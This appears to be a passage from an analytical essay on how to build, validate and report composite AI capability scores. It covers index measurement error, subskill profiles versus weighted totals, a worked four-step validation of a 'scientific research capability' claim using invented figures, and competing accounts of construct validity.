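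Millimet and Paloyo exempt cases where the index is the attribute by definition, such as a poverty score whose weights come from a statute, because there is no separate true value to measure. The exemption seems to apply to an agentic score with published weights, but it covers only the weights. The score is defined by a system's actual subskills, while the researcher has only noisy scores on some tasks. In the example with a reliability of 0.854, the false effect of compute appeared even though the weights were assumed to be correct. Entering the reliability into the model as a known value, as van Riel and colleagues do in their three-stage method, would remove this part of the bias.

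The theorem also doesn't cover regressing a capability index on training compute, which is perhaps the regression AI researchers are most likely to run. The index is the outcome in that regression, and random error in an outcome makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't bias it, though other problems remain.

Noise in the index shrinks an effect reported in standard deviations of that index, because it inflates the standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.854, a true effect of 0.50 becomes $0.50 \times \sqrt{0.854} = 0.46$. Millimet and Paloyo cite 2025 work by Stoetzer and colleagues, who found that estimating a latent outcome first and its response to a treatment afterwards is generally biased, and who propose a hierarchical item response model instead.

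A second problem is error that grows with compute. Larger training runs often use more text, which may include more of the test questions and their answers. The index would then overstate the capability of the largest systems, and the slope on compute would be too steep. Collecting more systems wouldn't correct this. Cadogan and Lee's objection also applies to the slope, because it is a weighted sum of the slopes for coding, science and the index's other components. The index may therefore climb steadily with compute even if one component has stopped improving.

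The theorem does matter for an obvious extension of Epoch's work. Ho and colleagues used the index alone to predict time horizons, and both rise with release date. The extension would add release date to the regression to see whether the index predicts anything beyond general progress. But the index measures capability imperfectly, and capability correlates with date, so the date's coefficient would probably reflect some of the index's predictive power. A small coefficient for the index would therefore not show that it merely tracks time.

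Random assignment removes the bias for one of the two coefficients. If a company gives new tools to half of its systems at random, having the tools doesn't correlate with prior capability. The company can then control for an agentic index and still estimate the effect of the tools correctly, even though the estimated effect of capability may be wrong.

In simulations and in data on the 2024 US election, Millimet and Paloyo found that conclusions were often artefacts of the chosen index. They recommend that researchers state their measurement model, then compare results across several defensible indices and with methods that don't use an index. This objection applies almost in full to anyone who uses an AI score to explain another variable or to control for capability, but not to someone who only wants to report the score.

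### Would a profile do the job better?

The last objection is that the upper level of the model is unnecessary. Lee and Cadogan's *Problems with formative and higher-order reflective variables* (2013) goes further for reflective models, arguing that higher-order reflective constructs are invalid and that using them damages theory. It recommends several replacements, including the formative model. Temme and Diamantopoulos's 2016 rejoinder defends reflective higher-order models as legitimate.

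"Invalid" seems too strong, because a Type I model with four or more subskills makes predictions about their correlations that data can refute. If a general capability passed that test and the training experiments described earlier, dropping it would discard a useful finding. This defence doesn't cover researchers who assume a general capability without testing for it. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* similarly argues that the reflective assumptions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the source of the AGI Score's list of abilities, should be tested.

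Someone who accepts Lee and Cadogan's objections to reflective upper levels and Edwards's objections to formative ones is left with only a profile of subskill scores. Readers can calculate a total from the profile using any weights they like, but they can't recover the profile from a total, so publishing the profile never gives them less information. A profile would also have shown the drop in accuracy after the first training change.

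A profile can still be harder to use, mainly because it often doesn't rank systems. Suppose three subskills have normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.3. One system will be ahead on all three in about 40 percent of pairs. At 0.79, the average correlation among Zhu's benchmarks, the share is 68 percent. In the remaining pairs, anyone who wants to say which system is better has to weigh one subskill against another. Each additional subskill makes it less likely that one system is ahead on all of them.

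Profiles also make selective reporting easier. If two systems are equally good at ten subskills and the errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one subskill will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5 percent level. The developer whose system came out ahead by chance can then advertise that subskill. A total with fixed weights gives the developer only one comparison to report.

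A company choosing one AI system to buy does not need a published total score. It can decide from a profile of subskill scores by applying weights that match its own work. A published total saves it that step only if the publisher's weights are close to its own. The total is most useful at the start, for cutting a long list of systems down to a few that deserve a closer look.

A weighted sum is sometimes the wrong way to decide, because it lets strength in one subskill offset weakness in another. Kruasom suggests treating an organisation's capabilities as formative if they are resources that can't substitute for one another. If an agent's subskills can't substitute for one another either, a company could set a minimum for each and choose the cheapest system that meets them all, without calculating a total.

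A regulatory threshold is the hardest case for profiles, because a rule has to sort every system into one of two groups. The authority must also be free to define what counts. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or an authority decrees which criteria make up the construct, as in professional accreditation. Defining a construct by decree is a weakness in a scientific theory but normal for a legal standard.

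The choice between a total and a profile still affects which systems the rule covers. Suppose a regulator wants extra safeguards for systems that could help criminals break into computers. It tests three subskills (finding weaknesses, writing attack code and avoiding detection) and requires safeguards for any system that averages at least 0.70. A system that scores 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 has to add safeguards. One that scores 0.98, 0.55 and 0.50 averages 0.68 and is exempt, although it finds almost every weakness and could be more useful than the first system to a criminal who can do the rest. The regulator could cover it by requiring safeguards for any system that reaches 0.90 on any subskill, a rule that gives a yes or a no from a profile.

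A rule that catches any system scoring at least 0.90 on one subskill is also much more sensitive to noise than a rule that requires an average of 0.90. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 0.80 on each of three subskills, and each is tested with twenty independent tasks. The system has a 50 percent chance of passing at least eighteen tasks on one or more subskills and being wrongly caught by the first rule. The averaging rule would wrongly catch it only 3 percent of the time. With 200 tasks per subskill, the first rule's error rate falls below 0.1 percent. A regulator that can run the extra tasks has little reason to rely on a total if it is worried about a particular skill. A regulator that only wants a list of the most generally capable systems, perhaps to inspect them, could use a total with published weights and look at the subskill profiles during the inspection.

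## How should a claim about a broad AI capability be structured and checked?

Suppose a developer announces that its new system "has strong scientific research capability", and a research institute has to decide how much of its work to give the system. The institute has to check the subskills and their combination separately, because the two levels need different evidence. Sarstedt and colleagues note that researchers often make mistakes here, for example when they assess the reliability of a two-level construct. *Construct Measurement and Validation Procedures in MIS and Behavioral Research* (MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Podsakoff, 2011) sets out ten steps for building a measure, with different checks for reflective and formative constructs. An AI evaluator can condense the ten steps into four.

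### Step 1: Define the capability and its use

MacKenzie and colleagues warn that researchers often name a construct and assume they have defined it. A definition should state the kind of property and the entity that has it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, points out that agentic tests score a model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and steers its work. The same model may do better in another scaffold, so a claim based on such a test has to name both as the entity.

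The word "strong" also needs a stated comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The paper examines the claim that current systems are artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychometric profile or on efficiency at learning new skills. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI had replaced workers.

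He chose and scored the definitions alone, so another person might get a different pattern. His advice to record who wrote a definition, and what they gain from it, still seems right, because a developer could otherwise define scientific research as whatever its system does best.

The institute might define the capability as a model's ability, in a named scaffold and with one day of computing time, to take a question in computational biology from a person and reach a conclusion that the data support. "Strong" means better than the average of a group of graduate researchers given the same tasks, tools and time. The institute will use the result to decide which parts of its projects to hand over to the model. The definition excludes choosing the question and working in a laboratory, so even a perfect score would not support a claim about either.

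MacKenzie and colleagues also advise against defining a construct only by its consequences. If the institute defined the capability as whatever produces discoveries, it could no longer test whether more capable systems discover more.

The next step is to list the subskills, which here are literature search, experiment design, implementation (writing and running the code) and data analysis. MacKenzie and colleagues ask whether each part is distinct from the others, and whether leaving it out would significantly narrow the construct. Experiment design is distinct, since a system can write working code for a badly designed experiment, and leaving it out would significantly narrow the construct. Writing a journal article is also distinct, but leaving it out doesn't narrow the construct, because the capability as defined ends when the system reaches a conclusion.

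To show that the list is complete enough, the institute needs evidence of what its research involves, such as staff records of recent projects. If the records showed that staff spend a quarter of their time checking surprising results, the institute would need to add that as a subskill.

Existing benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a set of subskills is complete. Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory includes PaperBench (reproducing machine-learning papers), CORE-Bench (reproducing published results), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and HLE (expert-written questions). An index of these four would measure plenty of implementation but very little experiment design, because the AI system is given each study, competition or question.

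The definition also has to specify how the parts combine. In MacKenzie and colleagues' account, researchers add parts that can compensate for one another and multiply parts that are all necessary. Their example of the second kind is a speaker's credibility, which requires both expertise and trustworthiness. They knew of no measurement model that multiplied the parts.

For research, the choice between averaging and multiplying subskill scores makes a large difference. Suppose a system passes 80 percent of literature-search tasks, 45 percent of experiment-design tasks, 75 percent of implementation tasks and 60 percent of data-analysis tasks. Its average is 65 percent. If a project needed one success of each kind, and these were independent, the system would complete only about 16 percent of projects ($0.80 \times 0.45 \times 0.75 \times 0.60 \approx 0.16$). An average is defensible here because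 the institute is handing over separate parts and not whole projects.

### Step 2: Test each subskill as a reflective construct

The institute can start checking its tasks before it runs any AI system. MacKenzie and colleagues recommend that experts rate every task from 1 to 5 on how well it captures each subskill. An analysis of variance that compares each expert's own ratings then tests whether a task scores higher on its intended subskill than on the others. A task that asks the system to repair an analysis script and interpret the output might get 5 for implementation and 4 for data analysis, in which case the institute should probably split it in two. Having experts also rate the tasks on neighbouring abilities, such as general programming or recall of facts, helps to find tasks that measure something unintended. Experts can reliably tell apart only eight to ten subskills or abilities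 at a time.

The evaluator next checks whether the tasks for one subskill have a single dimension by fitting a model with one latent variable and seeing how well it reproduces the correlations between tasks. The usual cut-offs are about 0.95 or more for CFI, which compares the model with one in which the tasks are unrelated, and no more than about 0.06 for RMSEA and 0.08 for SRMR, which measure the remaining misfit. The equal-products condition on sets of four tasks checks the same thing, and MacKenzie and colleagues recommend testing all the sets at once.

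For the reliability of the subskill score, their cut-off is 0.70. To check that the tasks are valid indicators of the subskill, they want the average variance extracted, the mean of the squared standardised loadings, to be above 0.50:

$$\mathrm{AVE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i^2$$

This second cut-off suits surveys with a few graded questions per construct, but it would reject good AI tests. As calculated earlier, twenty tasks with an average correlation of 0.2 give a reliability of 0.83. Their average variance extracted is only 0.2, and adding more tasks of the same quality would not raise it. An evaluator who deleted every task with a squared loading below 0.50 might have none left. MacKenzie and colleagues, however, allow such deletions only when the remaining items still cover every essential aspect of the subskill.

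The strict test of separation has the same weakness. It requires the average variance extracted to exceed the squared correlation between two subskills, so when the average variance extracted is 0.2, any correlation above 0.45 fails. Zhu's benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average. For pass/fail tasks, Desai and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it shows directly whether treating two subskills as separate improves predictions of individual results.

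Correlations can't rule out that something else produced the scores, so MacKenzie and colleagues want researchers to run more experiments. For a Type II construct, they advise manipulating each subskill separately. This is easy with AI. The institute could remove the system's search tool and check whether literature-search scores fall while data-analysis scores stay the same. With 60 tasks per subskill, a fall from 0.80 to 0.50 would be 3.6 standard errors, so testing one system is enough to detect it. The institute could also compare systems that should differ, such as a model before and after training on experimental protocols.

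### Step 3: Test the combination by other means

Checks that require the subskills to correlate with one another aren't appropriate at the upper level, though some are still used there. For formative second-order constructs, MacKenzie and colleagues suggest an adequacy coefficient above 0.50, where the coefficient is the average share of variance that each subskill shares with the total. With four equally weighted subskills that all correlate at $\rho$, the coefficient is $(1+3\rho)/4$, so it exceeds 0.50 only if $\rho$ is above one third. With ten subskills, $\rho$ would have to exceed 0.44. The rule therefore requires correlations that a formative construct doesn't need, and a low value is no reason to reject the construct.

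**Coverage.** The rating procedure from Step 2 can't find a missing subskill, because the experts see only the columns the evaluator wrote. The institute should first ask a separate group to list the steps of a good project without showing them its own list. If several of them mention checking the data for errors and no subskill includes it, the total omits part of what they mean by scientific research. MacKenzie and colleagues regard an inadequate set of components as a serious danger for formative constructs, and no statistic computed from the chosen components alone can reveal this problem.

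**Overlap.** The variance inflation factor measures how far the other subskills already account for one subskill. The evaluator regresses subskill $j$ on the others, takes the share of variance explained, $R_j^2$, and calculates

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

A variance inflation factor of 4 means that overlap has doubled the standard error of a subskill's estimated weight. If four subskills all correlate at 0.79, each has a factor of 3.65. MacKenzie and colleagues treat values above 10 as a sign of redundancy, while *Formative measurement model*, an online guide, lists cut-offs of 5 and 3.3. These four subskills would pass the cut-offs of 10 and 5 but fail the one of 3.3. To reach 10, they would all have to correlate at about 0.92.

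Overlap between subskills matters even when the evaluator has fixed the weights, because it causes double counting. If implementation and data analysis turned out to be one skill under two names, equal weights would give that skill half of the total weight instead of a third.

An evaluator who estimates subskill weights from an outcome should check their size, sign and confidence intervals, because overlap between subskills can produce misleading weights. Suppose that implementation and data analysis correlate at 0.90 with each other, and at 0.60 and 0.50 respectively with the share of a system's conclusions that hold up. A regression on both gives implementation a standardized weight of 0.79 and data analysis a weight of −0.21, even though systems that are better at data analysis tend to have a larger share of conclusions that hold up.

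MacKenzie and colleagues would consider dropping a subskill only if its weight was nonsignificant, its variance inflation factor was above 10, and the other subskills still covered the whole definition. They expect this to be rare. Merging the two overlapping subskills seems better than dropping one, because the total then still includes the tasks for both. For small pilot samples, *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (Muñoz, 2025) takes the weights from the literature and expert advice instead of estimating them.

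**Agreement with an overall measure.** Redundancy analysis compares the total with a separate measure of the whole construct. In surveys, this measure is usually one general question, such as how satisfied people are with their job overall. In a study that Sarstedt and Ringle co-wrote, a single question did better than several in a small sample, and several did only marginally better in larger samples. For the institute, the equivalent is a panel of scientists who read complete project records and rate the research as a whole, without seeing the subskill scores.

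MacKenzie and colleagues recommend using two overall measures with unrelated errors. This allows the disturbance term to be estimated and keeps the construct's meaning from shifting with the choice of outcomes. Two panels working separately would be enough to provide these measures.

Users of partial least squares usually require a correlation of at least 0.708 between the total and the overall measure, so that the total explains at least half of the variance in that measure. Measurement noise can make that impossible. If the total has a reliability of 0.85 and one scientist's rating has a reliability of 0.60, the highest expected correlation is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.60} = 0.71$, even if both measure exactly the same thing. Averaging the ratings of three scientists raises that maximum to 0.83. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the panel was too small.

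**Prediction.** The outcome to be predicted should come from outside both the battery and the panel. The institute could use the share of a system's conclusions that an independent team confirms when it repeats the analysis. It should set the weights before testing the predictions on systems released later. The total should also predict better than release date. The institute should check whether the four separate scores predict better than the total, because structural and predictive tests can disagree, as they did for Zhu.

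### What a few dozen systems allow

Most of these statistics are limited by the shortage of AI systems described earlier. In the collection described by Stanford AIMS Lab, PaperBench has results for 9 systems, CORE-Bench for 15, HLE for 19 and MLE-bench for 30, so at most nine systems can have scores on all four.

MacKenzie and colleagues report recommended minimums of 100 to 500 cases for exploratory factor analysis, though 60 to 100 can be enough when the items have much in common and each factor has strong indicators. For estimating effects, SmartPLS's *Assessing PLS-SEM Results Part II* gives a minimum of 54 cases if the predictors explain about a quarter of the variance, and about 275 if the smallest effect of interest is 0.15. The second minimum is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the smallest effect that could be reliably detected is about 0.45 with 30 systems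 and about 0.83 with nine.

| Check | What it needs | With 9 to 30 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of tasks and coverage | Experts, no AI systems | Works |
| Rerunning the tasks, or removing a tool | One system | Works |
| One dimension per subskill, and separation between subskills | At least 60 to 100 systems in good conditions | Fails |
| Variance inflation factor | Many more systems than subskills | Gives only a rough warning; with nine systems it averages 2.0 for four unrelated subskills |
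| Estimated weights | Dozens to hundreds of systems | Detects only very large weights |
| Redundancy analysis | About 86 systems to show that an observed correlation of 0.80 is really above 0.708 | Inconclusive; with 30 systems, the true value could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Prediction of a criterion | Similar numbers, plus new systems for testing | Detects only a strong relation |

The institute can partly solve this by testing several hundred openly available models on the same tasks and checking the dimensions of each subskill in those results. It then has to assume that the tasks work the same way for the newest systems. That assumption is shaky for long agentic tasks, because many open models will fail nearly all of them, and tasks that every model fails provide no information about dimensions.

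Because there are so few systems, evidence for the upper level has to come mainly from experts, and any regression should serve only as a warning sign.

### Step 4: Report the profile, the total, its error and its range

Suppose the institute gives the system 60 tasks per subskill and gives the same tasks to a group of graduate researchers. These are the invented pass rates from Step 1, with intervals that treat the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool:

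| | System | 95% interval | Average graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Experiment design | 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Implementation | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Data analysis | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.63 |

The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling tasks, so the institute also needs to show how much the total depends on the weights. Suppose its experts disagree about the right weights, but none would give any subskill less than 15 percent or more than 40 percent. Within those limits, the total is lowest, at 0.59, with 40 percent on experiment design, 30 percent on data analysis and 15 percent on each of the others. It is highest, at 0.70, with 40 percent on literature search, 30 percent on implementation and 15 percent on each of the others. The system's lead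 over the researchers ranges from −0.02 to +0.06, and is largest when the 40 percent goes to implementation rather than literature search.

The developer's claim therefore fails as worded. The total is 0.02 above the researchers' average, which is well within the error, and the lead disappears under some reasonable weights. The profile supports a narrower claim, that the system implements experiments better than the average graduate researcher but designs them worse, so the institute could hand implementation to the system and keep the design work.

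The institute should also avoid saying how much better one score is than another. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post from 2026, someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test while a friend gets four is probably better at maths, but not "50% better". A rough relation between score and ability is enough to support a ranking, but measuring the size of a difference requires a nearly exact relation, which AI tests don't have. Even Epoch's index, which has a carefully fitted scale, first put GPT-5 at about 2.7 and later at 150 because Epoch had changed the units. A score that predicts the share of confirmed conclusions would avoid this problem, since that share is meaningful in itself.

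### Do these checks amount to validity?

Philosophers of psychology disagree about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts and defends the oldest, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. On this account, researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores show those relations.

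Freiesleben uses reasoning as his example. What he calls tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, correspond to subskills here, and he defines the score for reasoning as their weighted average. His design is therefore close to Type II, even though he takes the list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It has four stages:

1. Before building any test, specify which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other capabilities. His example predicts a positive relation with working memory and none with emotional intelligence.
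2. Build a test for each task. Check that its items represent the task, that they weren't in the systems' training data, that it agrees with independent tests of the same task, and that it predicts any outside outcome it is supposed to stand for.
3. Calculate the capability scores for many systems and compare their correlations with the predictions.
4. Where they conflict, revise the tests or the network.

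No rule determines whether to revise the benchmarks or the network at the last stage. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only begun to validate them. He also notes that revising the network changes what the word "reasoning" means. The developer in the example therefore couldn't drop an inconvenient relation and go on making the same claim about "scientific research".

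Predictions that two capabilities are unrelated will be hard to use with AI systems. Almost all capabilities improve with release date, so even very different tests will correlate across a mix of old and new systems, and a good test would fail such a prediction. The institute would do better to compare systems from the same year and predict which correlation will be stronger, for example that its total correlates more strongly with confirmed conclusions than with success at customer service.

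Denny Borsboom raises a more basic objection to the network account: few psychological terms, if any, have a network precise enough to identify them. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas evaluators can easily run one more benchmark on the same language model. But more benchmarks add relations to check without adding systems to check them on, and with only nine systems, an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with true values from 0.29 to 0.96. The reply therefore works for the thousands of small open models but is much weaker for systems that can attempt a research project.

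Borsboom's account of validity is causal. As MacKenzie and colleagues quote it, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and "variations in the attribute causally produce variations" in the results. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models. Researchers who study the internals of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as locating Paris, representing the Golden Gate Bridge or adding numbers, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.

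Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, as Freiesleben presents them, ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Their account does not depend on any claim about what exists inside the system. Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in working out what the construct is, and that it makes validity depend on so many considerations, including the ethics of using the test, that it is hard to say when anyone has established it.

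| Account | Items and subskill | Subskills and broad capability |
|---|---|---|
| Network (Cronbach and Meehl, Freiesleben) | Independent tests of experiment design agree, and relate to tests of other skills as predicted | The total relates to other capabilities and outcomes as the definition implies |
| Inferential (Messick, Kane) | The evidence supports generalising from these tasks to experiment design in computational biology | The reasons for the list and the weights support the decision to hand over work, including the cost of getting it wrong |
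| Causal (Borsboom) | Experiment design exists as an attribute, and changing it changes the scores | For a common cause, changing it changes all the subskills; a formed total can't meet the condition |

A formed total fails the causal standard because, as Edwards argued, it isn't a separate thing from its parts that could cause anything. Borsboom accepts that such a summary can still be useful, for example to predict an outcome.

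Freiesleben allows that the accounts of validity may complement one another, and subskills seem to call for a different account than the total formed from them. Causal evidence is realistic for a subskill, since evaluators can remove a tool or add some training and see how the scores change. A formed total is easier to defend in Messick and Kane's way, by showing that its parts and weights suit a stated use. Once enough systems exist, the network account is most useful for checking the total against predictions made beforehand.

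### Matching the wording to the evidence

In these terms, the developer's sentence would have to change depending on which parts of the evidence it has:

| Claim about | Evidence needed | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subskill | Experts agree on what the tasks measure; one dimension; adequate reliability; separation from other subskills; scores that respond when the skill changes | "In this scaffold, the system is better than the average graduate researcher at implementing experiments in computational biology" | "It is 25 percent better at implementation" |
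| A formed total, as a summary | Published definition, subskills and weights; expert review of coverage; the error; the range under other weights | "It averages 0.65 (0.59 to 0.71) on four research subskills, and 0.59 to 0.70 under other defensible weights" | "It solved the problem because of its scientific capability" |
| A formed total, as a predictor | Accurate predictions for systems released after the evaluator set the weights, and better ones than release date alone gives | "Systems with higher totals reach more conclusions that other teams confirm" | "Any training that raises the total will lead to more confirmed conclusions" |
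| A common cause | At least four subskills whose correlations fit a single cause; training experiments in which untrained subskills improve in fixed proportions | "The results fit a single research ability that affects all four subskills" | "It has a general scientific ability", on the strength of high correlations or one dominant factor |
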